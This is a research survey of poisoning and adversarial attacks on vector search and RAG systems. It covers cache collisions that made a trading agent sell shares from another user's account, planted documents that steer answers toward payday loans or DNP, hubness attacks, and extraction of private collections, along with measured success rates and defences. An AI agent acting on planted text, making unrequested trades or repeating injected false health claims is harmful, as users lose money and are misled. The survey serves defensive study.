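### Queries that an agent writes

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, choosing tools and writing its own searches. If it reads an email or web page and then searches for something mentioned there, whoever wrote that text has influenced the query, and the user bears the consequences. The writer may not need an optimised string, since ordinary words are often enough to steer a search. An optimised string would help a writer who wanted results that a reader would not expect from the visible text.

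In Gupta and colleagues' tool-choice tests on API-Bank, crafted strings selected the same tool as a real request 69% to 91% of the time. But they sent the strings straight to the search, so these rates apply to an agent only if it copies the string exactly. Shuffling the groups spoiled the effect, so an agent that paraphrases or shortens its source would probably spoil it too. An operator can run the gibberish check on the agent's queries as well as the user's, and log which document each query drew on.

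A shared cache exposes an agent more directly. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* planted entries in a cache of tool calls and their results, and 90.6% of the attempted collisions succeeded. The agent then chose the correct tool 8.7% of the time, down from 93.2%, and answered correctly 3.2% of the time, down from 87.0%. In a demonstration with a trading agent, the attacker planted an entry containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When a second user asked about market news, the cache returned that entry and the agent placed the order from the second user's account. Requiring the user to confirm each order would have stopped the sale.

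### Duplicates and moderation

Some sites merge questions that a model classifies as duplicates. An attacker can attach an advertisement to a popular question by getting the model to classify it as a duplicate. Song and colleagues tested this attack on question pairs from Quora, a question-and-answer site. The model classified 97.3% of nonsense collisions and 88.8% of fluent ones as paraphrases of the target question. It processed both texts together, so the test does not measure duplicate detection by embedding alone. The results show that such a model does not reliably stop an attacker who can optimise against it directly. It still helps as a second stage after an embedding search, because the attacker must then find one text that works against both models.

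In image moderation, the uploader usually wants to avoid a match. Tolias and colleagues describe earlier attacks that do this by changing an image so that it looks the same to a person but its vector is no longer near those of other pictures of the same object. Feng and colleagues' attack on compressed image search, described above, had the same effect. Such attacks harm the people the filter was meant to protect. The opposite attack would give a harmless-looking picture the vector of a banned one, so that the system blocks whoever shares it. Tolias and colleagues' method could in principle produce such a picture, though they tested it only on ordinary image retrieval.

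Adding a second embedding model from another family makes both attacks harder if the attacker cannot obtain that model. When Tolias and colleagues optimised disguised queries against AlexNet and ResNet18 together, the queries lost only 5.5 points on AlexNet and 0.8 on ResNet18, so two models the attacker knows offer little more protection than one.

A string that looks like harmless noise can also pass a filter that checks the query's text and still retrieve what a blocked request would have retrieved.

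### Sweeping a private collection

An attacker can extract the internal documents behind a RAG chatbot by varying the query until the answers have covered the whole collection. With 50,000 passages and five retrieved per query (k = 5), that takes at least 10,000 queries. If each query returned five passages at random, reaching 95% of the collection would take about 30,000 queries (50,000/5 × ln 20). Ordinary questions would probably need more, since they cluster around popular topics and keep returning the same passages.

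A copy of the embedding model would let the attacker work more systematically, by choosing queries whose vectors lie far from those already used. Crafted strings could help reach some of these regions, but Gupta and colleagues targeted the vectors of real queries, and an arbitrary point in the space may have no text near it. In a RAG system, the attacker also has to get the model to repeat the passages, because a summary reveals less than the text itself.

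A sweep is easy to see in the logs because the number of distinct passages the account has retrieved keeps growing, whereas an ordinary user's levels off. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the 30,000 queries in the example would take a month, which gives the operator time to notice unless the attacker spreads the work over many accounts.

Access rights protect the documents even if nobody notices a sweep. The system should apply each user's permissions before the search selects the top-k, so that a sweep collects only what the account could already open. Removing forbidden passages after the search also hides their text, but it leaves the user with fewer than k results, so the user can infer that the collection holds something close to the query.

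## Planted documents aimed at chosen queries or topics

A crafted query mostly affects whoever sends it, but a planted document keeps reaching people who ask ordinary questions until someone removes it. The attacker doesn't need an account on the search system, only a way to put text into a source the system indexes, such as a Wikipedia page, a website or a company's internal knowledge base.

In a RAG system, a planted document has to get into the prompt and then change the answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, state this as two conditions for a question Q, a planted text P and a false answer R that the attacker has chosen. The retrieval condition holds if P is in the top-k for Q. The generation condition holds if the language model answers R when P is the only passage in its prompt. P usually shares the prompt with other passages, so meeting the generation condition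 makes success likely but not certain.

The conditions can conflict, because the text closest to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text. If Q is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and R is "Tim Cook", one piece is a short, news-like passage in which Cook leaves Apple for OpenAI. The attacker has a language model write this passage and asks for new versions until a model that reads only the passage answers "Tim Cook", which took between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts on average. The other piece goes in front and moves the combined text's vector closer to the question's. An attacker who has the embedding model can optimise this piece, but copying the question works about as well.

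### What each condition contributes

Zou and colleagues planted five such texts for each of 100 factual questions per collection, and the search returned five texts per question. When each planted text began with a copy of the question and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the answer success rate was 97% on a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia texts, 99% on another of 5.2 million, and 91% on 8.8 million web passages. With seven other language models, the rate ranged from 88% to 98%.

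They also tried texts that meet only one of the conditions. The table gives the results on the collection of 2.7 million.

| Planted text | Occupancy of the top five | Answer success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless text optimised to match many questions | 99% | 1% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer, with the question in it | 73% | 62% |
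| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The top two rows show that a retrieval success rate is a poor guide to what users will read. The false passage alone took only about half of the places but changed more than two thirds of the answers. On the larger Wikipedia collection, it took 99% of the places and changed every answer, presumably because those passages name the same people and works as the questions.

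The 97% success rate was measured when almost all the retrieved text was planted. When the search returned more than five texts, genuine ones filled the extra places and the answer success rate fell. Zou and colleagues scored answers by text matching, which introduced only a small error here. Human readers put the rate for GPT-4 at 92% instead of 97%.

More elaborate RAG designs lowered the rate somewhat. It was between 70% and 87% for Self-RAG, in which the model decides when to use the retrieved text and checks its own output, and CRAG, which grades the retrieved texts first. For an agent that wrote its own searches, it was 72%, 58% and 52% on the three collections. The agent's searches can differ from the question that the planted text copies, which may explain part of the drop.

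Collection size made no difference, as the same questions gave rates of 94% to 100% on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia texts. A text that opens with the user's exact question is so close to that question that adding genuine texts rarely pushes it out of the results.

Five texts per question may be more than an attacker can place. *DenialRAG* (2026) argues that a realistic attacker edits one public paragraph or creates one indexed page, and notes that a single document can mislead a RAG system. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits its attack to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. In *DenialRAG*'s comparison, no attack or defence was strongest across all models and datasets, so a system that resists one planted text may still be misled by another.

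An attacker needs little effort when nobody else has written about a subject. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes on a web page with an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within a day, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT repeated the ranking, while Claude did not. Those products search the live web, so the episode is not a test of a vector index. Still, the page met both conditions with plain prose, because it had no competitors for the question and no genuine text contradicted it.

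### Questions the attacker has not seen

Copying the question works only if the attacker can guess it. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* is the source of the meaningless text in the table. In this earlier work, Zhong and colleagues tried to avoid the need to guess by making one passage that would be returned for a broad range of questions. They started with a random passage and a sample of questions. At each step they picked one token of the passage, used the embedding model's gradients to estimate which replacement would most raise the average similarity to the questions, and swapped it in. After 5,000 steps, they had a string of 50 tokens. To plant several passages, they grouped the questions by similarity and made one passage for each group.

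The result depended on the embedding model. With Contriever, which is trained without labelled question-passage pairs, one passage among 2.7 million texts reached the top 20 for 84.2% of questions that the attack had not used. With DPR, which is trained on such pairs, 50 passages succeeded for 18.8% of questions, and passing 50% took 500 passages. The Contriever passages also worked in other collections, including a financial one, where 50 of them succeeded for 94.1% of questions. They almost never worked on a different embedding model, and they had no effect on BM25, which ranks texts by shared words.

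Zhong and colleagues then kept a fixed conspiracy slogan at the start of each passage and optimised only the rest. The retrieval success rate fell from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten passages, and from 84.2% to 11.7% with one. A readable message takes up space that could otherwise hold text optimised to move the passage's vector closer to those of the questions.

A narrow topic is easier to attack than a mixture of questions because its question vectors lie closer together. A passage's average inner product with n questions equals its inner product with the mean of the n question vectors, so the attacker can aim the passage at that mean. Suppose every vector has length 1 and the questions have an average cosine similarity of s with one another. For large n, the mean then has a length of about √s, which is also the highest average similarity any passage can have to the questions. With s = 0.5, as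 for questions on a common subject, this limit is 0.71. With s = 0.1 it is 0.32, and genuine passages that answer each question will usually score higher. Grouping similar questions helps the attacker because s is higher within each group.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, aim at this centre with a stronger optimiser. Their method, GASLITE, keeps the attacker's message at the start of the passage and adjusts the 100 tokens after it, changing several in each round. It averages gradients over many slightly altered versions of the text to estimate them better. It also discards any string that the model would split into different tokens once it is saved as plain text. An attacker can plant only text, and the older method lost much of its effect when its tokens were converted to text and back, sometimes doing worse than a passage filled with copies of the question.

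They tested nine embedding models on 8.8 million web passages, with three levels of knowledge about the questions.

| What the attacker knows | Planted passages | Result on the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | First place every time, on all nine models |
| The subject, with sample questions about it | 10 | In the top ten for more than half, on six of the nine models |
| Only a sample of questions on all subjects | 100 | In the top ten for 5% to 20%, on most models |

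In the exact-question test, the messages were toxic statements unrelated to the questions. None reached the top ten on its own, but each ranked first with the optimised ending, so this attack makes a search return unrelated content for a question the attacker has chosen. The attacker needs a copy of the embedding model, though many systems use a public one. The endings are gibberish unless the attacker also optimises for fluency, which made the attack less successful but did not stop it from working.

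The other tests used messages relevant to the subject. In one, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and added ten passages advertising it to a corpus of 8.8 million. When these passages had optimised endings, the brand appeared in the top ten results for 76.2% of questions about buying a phone, about as often as the iPhone, whose keywords occur in some 115,000 passages. Without the endings, it never appeared in the top ten.

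They also loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat application that answers from a user's files, and added ten passages made for web-search questions about Potter. The application split the books into chunks, often joining a planted passage to genuine text. For 13 of 20 questions, at least one planted passage was still among the three passages given to the language model, and seven answers became negative about Potter. Without the optimised endings, the same message reached the model for one question and changed no answers. With only 20 questions, the 95% interval for the share of changed answers is about 15% to 59%.

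### Shifting the balance of a debate

For questions about opinions, an attacker may try to change which side's arguments the model reads, since there is no single false answer to plant. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) took more than 80 controversies from ProCon.org, which collects arguments for and against each one, and had a language model write up to 40 questions about each. For a chosen side, they picked the five documents supporting it that ranked lowest for those questions.

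The attack changed each document in two stages. First, a language model added subtopics that were relevant to the questions but missing from the document, altering at most about a fifth of the text and keeping its stance. Then an optimiser added a string of ten tokens, using the gradients of a public ranking model. On three embedding models that the attacker had no access to, the share of the top three results that supported the attacker's chosen side rose by 16 to 26 percentage points. In a separate comparison, the full method raised this share by 27 points, the string alone by 17, and the rewriting alone by 8.

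The effect on the answers was smaller. Gong and colleagues scored each answer 0 if it opposed the proposition, 1 if neutral and 2 if it supported it. The attack changed the score by an average of 0.48 to 0.50. Without an attack, the score still varied by an average of 0.24 to 0.25 between runs, so about half of the change is due to the planted documents.

They also asked 54 students to use a question-answering system for three rounds on each of two topics and then rate their own views from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). On whether people should become vegetarian, where the attack favoured the "for" side, the average was 0.45 with the clean system and 0.61 with the attacked one. On whether humans should colonise space, where the attack favoured the "against" side, the average was 0.76 with the clean system and 0.59 with the attacked one. With only 27 people in each group, some of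 the difference may come from the views they already held.

### What size and a graph index do to these attacks

Most of this research measured success with exact search. Chen and colleagues repeated two of the attacks with an HNSW index on Wikipedia collections of different sizes and found that larger collections and the index both reduce the attacks' success.

Collection size had by far the larger effect. PoisonedRAG's retrieval success on unseen questions fell from 90.8% to 9.6% when the collection grew from 10,000 to 100,000 documents. With 40 planted documents, Topic-FlipRAG's rate fell from 93.7% at 10,000 documents to 9.2% at 500,000. The rates fell mainly because a larger collection holds more genuine documents that fit each question better than a planted one does.

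To isolate the effect of the index, Chen and colleagues tested Topic-FlipRAG with exact search and HNSW on the same collections. On the questions used to build its documents, its retrieval success rate was 8.6 percentage points lower with HNSW at 500,000 documents and 17.4 points lower at a million. The trend was the same for unseen questions. The missed documents were close enough to the questions to rank in the top five, but the HNSW search never reached them. Testing with exact search therefore overstates how often a system with a graph index would return such documents.

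Chen and colleagues tested the older attacks under harder conditions than the original tests did. They built PoisonedRAG's 40 documents around ten questions, four for each, then tested them on 5,000 other questions. For Topic-FlipRAG, they rewrote documents from the bottom of a relevance ranking, as the original tests did, although Gong and colleagues had found that starting from the most relevant documents works better. The figures are also noisy. Retrieval does not depend on the model that writes the answer, yet PoisonedRAG's retrieval success at 500,000 documents was 5.6% in runs with one answering model and 9.2% with another.

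Testers should plant test documents in a copy of the full collection and search it through the live index. An invented product, like the phone brand, is a harmless payload that nobody could mistake for genuine content, and searching the answers for its name finds every success. Testing on a sample of 10,000 documents would exaggerate the risk from unseen questions, perhaps tenfold.

### Documents that lead the search to one another

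Chen and colleagues then designed an attack for these conditions. The attacker is the outsider described earlier, who can place a few documents in public sources and knows little about the target except that it uses HNSW. Every document promotes the same product or practice and repeats the same claim about its benefits.

A language model first writes 1,500 plausible questions about the topic, and a public embedding model groups them by meaning. Most of the planted documents are what Chen and colleagues call satellites. Each satellite answers a small cluster of similar questions, so that it can compete with genuine documents for those questions. A few general documents, the hubs, cover the vocabulary that all the clusters share. The attacker generates several versions of each document and keeps those that best match the questions and support the claim. For the satellites, the attacker makes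 a final selection, favouring versions that cover questions the others miss and lie close to a hub. A set of 40 documents has 2 hubs and 38 satellites, and a set of 60 has 4 hubs and 56 satellites.

The hubs are meant to exploit how HNSW links each new vector to others near it. A hub that lies between the satellites therefore tends to receive links from several of them. A search that expands any one planted document may then find a hub among its neighbours and, through the hub, more satellites. The attacker influences the graph's links only through the wording of the documents.

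In an index of 2 million documents, all the planted documents formed a single connected group, and about 45% of the satellites had a direct link to a hub. With 40 planted documents and ef_search at 128, a search that reached one of them then visited an average of 37.4 of the other 39.

The table shows the results on Wikipedia with the language model Llama 3.1-8B. The search returned five documents per question, and an answer counted as a success if it adopted the claim and promoted the product.

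| Collection | Retrieval, 40 planted | Answers, 40 planted | Retrieval, 60 planted | Answers, 60 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 88.7% | 41.3% | 89.6% | 42.7% |
| 1 million | 78.1% | 32.8% | 79.4% | 34.4% |
| 2 million | 72.5% | 29.5% | 74.0% | 31.3% |

In a corpus of 2 million documents, the adapted PoisonedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG had retrieval success rates of 0.4% and 1.8% with 40 planted documents. The new attack's rate also fell as the corpus grew, by 16 percentage points between 500,000 and 2 million documents, and nothing in the results suggests that the fall stops there. Planting 60 documents instead of 40 added less than two points.

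The rates depend on how crowded the topic is. With 40 planted documents in 2 million, retrieval success was 93.1% among texts on environmental health, but 49.3% among company filings and 48.0% among medical abstracts. On real questions from public datasets, retrieval success was 59.2% in the Wikipedia collection, where 24.1% of the answers promoted the product. That test had only about 77 questions per topic.

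When the target's embedding model differed from the attacker's stand-in, retrieval success at 2 million fell from 72.5% to 59.6% with one model and to 66.3% with another. This loss was modest compared with that of Zhong and colleagues' strings, which stopped working almost entirely on another model. Any competent embedding model places ordinary prose about diabetes near questions about diabetes, whereas a meaningless string exploits the details of one model. Keeping the embedding model secret is therefore little protection against well-written planted documents.

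### How much of this comes from the graph

The visits to 37 planted documents are not strong evidence for the design, because documents on one topic lie close together and a search in that area would find many of them without any hubs. As a better test, Chen and colleagues generated a new set of the same size with satellites only and compared it with the original at 2 million documents. The table shows how many percentage points the hubs added to retrieval success.

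| Search | Gain from hubs, 40 planted | Gain from hubs, 60 planted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| HNSW, ef_search 16 | 9.60 | 8.90 |
| HNSW, ef_search 256 | 1.40 | 1.31 |

The gain under exact search cannot come from the graph, so subtracting it leaves the part due to the graph's links. For 40 documents, that part is 8.9 points at ef_search 16 and 0.7 points at ef_search 256.

The hubs therefore matter when the search explores little of the graph. At ef_search 16, satellites alone reached 56.3% of questions and the full set 65.9%. Most of the attack's success comes from writing many documents that each fit a different kind of question, a method that would work against any index. A longer candidate list almost removes the hubs' advantage but does not reduce the attack, because the search then finds more of the satellites.

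Two checks suggest that the result does not depend on lucky placement. When Chen and colleagues deleted a random half of the 40 documents, the remaining 20 stayed connected and still reached 60.8% of questions at 2 million. They also built the index with the planted documents first, with the genuine documents first, and by adding the planted documents to a finished index. Retrieval success differed by at most 0.15 points, so controlling the order in which documents enter the index does not help an operator defend against this attack.

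### Keeping the claim attached to the text

The language model receives a planted document for about 72% of questions, but the attack changes only 29% to 31% of answers because the model repeats the planted claim in about four of every ten of those cases. Both models in the study, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B, are fairly small. A stronger model might repeat the claim less often, or it might follow the retrieved text more faithfully. Without any retrieved text, the two models mentioned the promoted products in under 1% of answers.

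The retrieval and generation conditions conflict here too. In the full attack, the documents make the promoted product the subject or cause of their factual statements, so that a model cannot easily use the facts without mentioning the product. When Chen and colleagues removed this rule, retrieval success rose by an average of 11.4 points, probably because the text stayed closer to questions that never name the product, but answer success fell by 6.9 points. Measuring only retrieval would therefore make the weaker attack look more dangerous.

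Systems usually split documents into chunks before embedding them, which can separate the part of a planted document that matches the query from the part that makes the attacker's claim. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that the success of planted documents depends heavily on chunk size and re-ranking. It also presents an attack designed for chunked collections that does much better, so chunking is a poor defence against an attacker who expects it.

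Chen and colleagues found that splitting documents into 512-token chunks with a 128-token overlap did not reduce the attack's success. In a corpus of 2 million documents, retrieval success with 40 planted documents went from 72.5% to 73.3%. A hub document fits in one chunk and a satellite document in about two, and each chunk still names the product and its supposed benefits. The attack also kept most of its success against the defences they tested, including query rewriting and re-ranking.

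### On topic and misleading

The planted documents in this study promote harmful claims. One set recommends payday loans for managing debt, and another ozone generators for mould. A third presents DNP, an industrial chemical that has killed people who took it to lose weight, as a treatment for obesity. Asked to choose between surgery and a supervised course of GLP-1 drugs, the model favoured the drugs and gave DNP as an example of a GLP-1 drug.

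These planted documents are on topic, and exact search returns them too. A test that counts every planted item as a failure will therefore record an embedding error, even though the embedding model has placed these documents correctly, because a text about treating obesity belongs near questions about treating obesity. The problem is the document's claim and the decision to index its source.

The 72% is therefore not evidence that a graph index can be made to return unrelated items. GASLITE's toxic statements are closer to such evidence, but the attacker in that test needed the exact question and a copy of the embedding model. A judge who labels results only as related or unrelated would label the DNP documents related. The judge needs a third label for text that is on topic but false, and has to check the claims against a trusted source because the documents read like reference entries.

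## Planted items that come back for unrelated queries

The planted DNP documents reach people who ask about obesity because the documents are about obesity. To also reach people who ask about tax or football, an item needs a vector that lies close to many unrelated queries. Such items, called hubs, also occur without an attacker. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang et al.) reports a search of 5,000 photos with 25,000 captions, five for each photo. An even split would rank each photo first for five captions, but the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102.

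### Why hubs form

The cause is a difference between two average distances.

1. Let c be the average of all the stored vectors, and let V be the average squared distance from a stored vector to c. V equals the variances of all the dimensions added together.
2. Pick two stored vectors x and y at random. In each dimension, the variance of x − y is the sum of their two variances. Adding up the dimensions gives an average squared distance of 2V between x and y.
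3. A new vector placed at c is therefore at a squared distance of about V from a typical stored vector, while the other stored vectors are at about 2V. They are roughly 1.41 times as far away.

To be a hub, the vector at c must be closer to many queries than their nearest stored vectors, not just closer than the average one. This doesn't happen in two dimensions, because distances vary so much that every vector has some very close neighbours. In hundreds of dimensions, a squared distance is the sum of many small terms whose variations mostly cancel out, so almost every pair of vectors has a squared distance near 2V.

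The table shows this for vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, which spreads them equally in all directions. It gives the squared distance from a typical vector to its nearest neighbour, divided by its squared distance to the centre. When this ratio is above 1, the centre is closer than any neighbour.

| Dimensions | 1,000 stored vectors | 1 million stored vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.000003 |
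| 10 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 768 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The same cancelling keeps nearly all ordinary items at a squared distance of about V from the centre c. Some are a little closer, and these become the natural hubs. A vector at squared distance s from c has an average squared distance of V + s to the others, so a smaller s brings it closer to all of them at once. Because the distances are so alike, a slightly smaller s is enough to put a vector into many top-k lists. An attacker can plant a vector at c itself, where s is zero.

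### The theorem and the measurements

In April 2026, Li and colleagues proved when a vector at the centre wins. Let n be the number of stored vectors and δ the probability of failure that one is willing to accept. Let S be the sum of the squared variances along the collection's principal directions, and L the largest of those variances. If

2(V − 2√(S × t₂)) > (1 − 1/n)(V + 2√(S × t₁) + 2L × t₁),

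with t₁ = ln(2/δ) and t₂ = ln(2(n − 1)/δ), then the centre is closer to a given stored vector than any other stored vector is, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The left side is a lower limit on the squared distances to all the other vectors, and the right side is an upper limit on the squared distance to the centre. The left side is 2V minus an allowance for chance, and the right side is V plus an allowance for chance. The allowance on the left grows with the logarithm of n, because a larger collection has more chances to contain an unusually close neighbour.

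Li and colleagues checked the condition with values from real 768-dimensional embeddings: V = 1.396, S = 0.00331 and L = 0.0108. For a million vectors, the left side was 1.830 and the right side 1.697, so the condition holds. They give δ as 0.1, but their values of t₁ and t₂ (3.69 and 17.50) correspond to δ = 0.05. At δ = 0.1 the two sides are about 1.85 and 1.66, so the error understates the margin. With the same variances and δ = 0.05, the condition would hold for up to about 170 million vectors.

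The theorem assumes that the vectors follow a normal distribution, but text embeddings don't. Li and colleagues used three BGE models to embed passages from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two Wikipedia passages. They measured the share of vectors that lay closer to the centre of the whole collection than to any other stored vector. With Euclidean distance, the share was 99% in a small collection but only 39% to 66% at 100,000 vectors, where the theorem would give at least 95% with the variances above. This is probably because passages on the same subject cluster together, so many have a neighbour much closer than a normal distribution would allow.

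A single central vector is therefore a weaker threat than the theorem suggests. The theorem's result holds again if the collection is split into groups of similar vectors, each with its own centre. With groups of about 100, more than 84% of vectors were closer to their group's centre than to any other stored vector, at every collection size tested. The results for queries were almost the same. However, the number of centres has to grow with the collection, so a collection of 100,000 vectors needs about 1,000 centres.

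### A thousand vectors near the centres

Li and colleagues describe the Black-Hole Attack, in which the attacker obtains the stored vectors, divides them into clusters, and computes each cluster's average. The attacker then inserts a few slightly varied copies of each average, with the number of copies proportional to the cluster's size, and attaches whatever text they want people to see. The attacker doesn't need to know what users will ask.

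In the main test, they put 1,000 such vectors, spread over 100 clusters, into collections of 100,000 taken from HotpotQA, MS MARCO (web search questions) and Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google). The table gives the occupancy of the top ten under exact search with cosine similarity, followed by the retrieval success rate.

| Collection | Contriever | BGE | GTE |
|---|---|---|---|
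| HotpotQA | 93.7%, 99.9% | 94.7%, 99.5% | 72.5%, 87.2% |
| MS MARCO | 80.5%, 94.9% | 71.4%, 87.7% | 57.9%, 77.1% |
| Natural Questions | 83.2%, 94.0% | 81.2%, 92.3% | 64.5%, 80.2% |

These errors come from the embeddings, and approximate indexes gave similar figures in most cases. With BGE on HotpotQA, nine or ten of the results in a typical list of ten would be planted items, whatever the question.

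Much of the effect depends on planting the vectors near the centres of separate clusters. When they all went near the centre of the whole collection, they took only about 30% of the places in the results. Planting 1,000 vectors over 100 clusters gives about ten per cluster, just enough for one cluster to fill a top ten, and planting 1,500 added almost nothing. But the planted vectors also took 75% to 80% of the places when the search returned 50 items, so planted vectors from several clusters must have outranked the genuine items for the same query.

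With 100 planted vectors (0.1% of the collection, or about one per cluster), occupancy under Contriever was 19.3% on HotpotQA, 25.2% on Natural Questions and 31.0% on MS MARCO. An average list of ten results still contained two or three planted items.

In a further test on ScienceQA, whose questions combine pictures and text, the planted vectors reached only 35.3% of queries at the same 1%. Occupancy was 33.4%, so when the planted vectors reached a query, they filled almost the whole list.

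The attacker may not need to copy the full collection. Li and colleagues report that copying 10% of the stored vectors gave more than half the occupancy of a full copy. An attacker who has the embedding model but none of the vectors can instead embed public question sets and plant items at their centres, because questions from different sources fall into similar regions.

The effect on answers is large. Li and colleagues attacked the vector store behind LongRAG, a question-answering system, and scored its answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

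| Questions | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.7 | 24.6 |
| 2WikiMQA | 46.3 | 23.2 |
| MuSiQue | 20.9 | 3.2 |

They suggest that the score only halved on the first two because the language model could still answer from its training. The fall in F1 measures how many right answers the system lost, not how often the model repeated the planted text, so a fall of 25 points is not the attack's answer success rate.

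All of this requires control of the stored vectors. An attacker who can only upload a picture or submit a document has to get the embedding model to produce the vector they want.

### One altered picture

Pictures can be altered fairly easily to come back for unrelated queries. Zhang and colleagues averaged the vectors of 100 random captions (0.4% of the test captions), then made small changes to the pixels of an ordinary photo to bring the direction of its vector as close as possible to that of the average. The search system embeds the altered photo like any other upload. With the embedding model ImageBind, the altered photo came first for an average of 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, about 207 times as many as the strongest natural hub.

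Their similarity figures show why one altered photo can beat so many correct ones. The captions have an average cosine similarity of 0.219 with one another. Their centre should therefore have a similarity of about 0.47 (the square root of 0.219) with each caption, and the measured average is 0.454. The altered photos reached 0.392. A genuine photo and its own caption average only 0.311, because image and text vectors occupy different regions. An altered photo is therefore more similar to a typical caption than the correct photo is.

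When Zhang and colleagues aimed the photo at the centre of the caption embeddings, it came first for 85.1% of captions, compared with 11.8% when they aimed it at the most central real caption.

A single hub takes only one place in each query's results. The right photo ranked first for 10.9% of queries, down from 48.4%, but it was still in the top ten for 79.8%, down from 81.0%. The attack therefore does much more harm to a system that uses only the first result than to a person who looks through ten.

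The attack was weaker when the queries and the stored items were of the same kind. Each range covers the embedding models that Zhang and colleagues tested on that task.

| Queries and collection | Items stored | Hub first | Hub in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, photos | 5,000 | 62–98% | 88–99.7% |
| Captions, sound clips | 816 | 52–58% | 81–86% |
| Photos, photos of birds | 200 | 4–20% | 67–91% |

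They also tried an image search application that Pinecone publishes as an example. The application uses a private variant of CLIP, a model that embeds images and text, so they optimised the hub on a public version. The hub came first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%. An image picked at random would reach the top five of this collection about 2.5% of the time, so the attack works without the exact model. But the collection and the queries were the same bird photos as in the table, so an unrelated result was a bird of the wrong species, and each hub started as one of those photos.

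A hub works better on an unknown model if it was optimised on a similar one. Zhang and colleagues optimised photos on three models and tested them on a fourth. The photos ranked first for 76.9% of captions on ImageBind and 76.2% on OpenCLIP-ViT, which share their core image encoder, but for 0.2% or less on the two other models. An attacker with no similar model could instead send up to 100,000 trial images to the target's embedding service. This method put the hub in the top ten for 15% to 23% of captions.

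The choice of sample captions also affects how often hubs rank first. Hubs made from video captions ranked first for 35.8% of the photo captions, hubs made from descriptions of sounds for 10.6%, and hubs made from descriptions of birds for 4.8%.

An attacker can also aim a hub at one subject, which makes it less conspicuous. Zhang and colleagues grouped the captions into 1,000 clusters and made hubs for single clusters. These hubs were the top result for every caption in their own cluster and for 8.6% of unrelated captions. Hubs built around one word, such as "cars", were the top result for 28.6% of captions with that word and 0.2% of the others.

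### What has followed

Most of the later work has gone into defence. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) makes hubs with Zhang and colleagues' method and tests whether a scanner finds them. Chang, Habler and Narajala announced the open-source scanner on Cisco's blog. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) proposes checking each item for hubness before it enters the collection, and *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) argues that such checks have a basic limit when planted items work together.

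The Cisco post also lists three "real-world incidents", but none is a case of a criminal using a hub against a live service. In the first, a shared document with hidden instructions led Google's Gemini to leak private emails. In the second, researchers used one document to make Microsoft 365 Copilot give false facts. Neither description involves a vector that lies close to unrelated queries. The third description mentions hubs, but researchers built them.

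### If the attacker can only submit text

An attacker cannot move a text document smoothly towards a centre, as Zhang and colleagues did with a photo, but can still get it close to a chosen point. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, strings of tokens optimised against a BGE model reached an average cosine similarity of 0.771 with a target query, and a single such document entered the results for 92% of the targets. Ben-Tov and Sharif got closer with GASLITE. On four models that use cosine similarity, their passages averaged 0.955 to 0.974 with the target query, even though each passage began with a fixed, unrelated message.

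If the queries in a cluster have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another, no text can average more than 0.71 similarity to them, as in the earlier example. A planted text that falls short of the cluster's centre, at cosine c to it, averages c times that limit. At c = 0.96 that is 0.68, but at 0.771 it is only 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 of an ordinary member of the cluster.

Those targets were real queries, so some text was bound to exist near them, but a centre is not the vector of any text and may have none nearby. The best evidence on centres comes from Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests on single subjects, which compared their ten passages with ten hypothetical vectors placed exactly at the centres of groups of questions. On every model, the passages achieved most of the hypothetical vectors' success. Having to write text is thus only a small handicap for an attacker who has the embedding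 model and targets one subject.

Reaching questions on all subjects is much harder. A hundred GASLITE passages reached the top ten for at most a fifth of these questions on most models, and a single passage reached it for none. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* reports results on the same 8.8 million passages, but with a weaker optimiser and a top-20 cutoff.

| Embedding model | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
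|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 75.2% | 92.2% | 98.6% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 2.4% | 20.9% | 34.9% |
| DPR, trained on several sets | 0.0% | 4.7% | 16.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.1% | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| ANCE | 0.0% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

Contriever is unusually vulnerable, and much of the early research on planted text used it. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that, because it ranks by inner product, optimised passages score highly by producing very long vectors. The second row shows how far ordinary further training reduces the weakness. A headline figure for one universal passage is therefore a poor guide to a system that uses a different model.

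Planted text optimised for chosen questions rarely appears in results for unrelated ones. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), the planted text reached 75% to 100% of the queries it was optimised for, 12% to 38% of other queries on the same topic, and none of 40 unrelated ones. With only 40 unrelated queries, a true rate of up to about 7% could still produce no hits. But Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they planted advertisements with prefixes optimised for 100 target queries. The advertisements reached every target query and at most 0.2% of ordinary ones.

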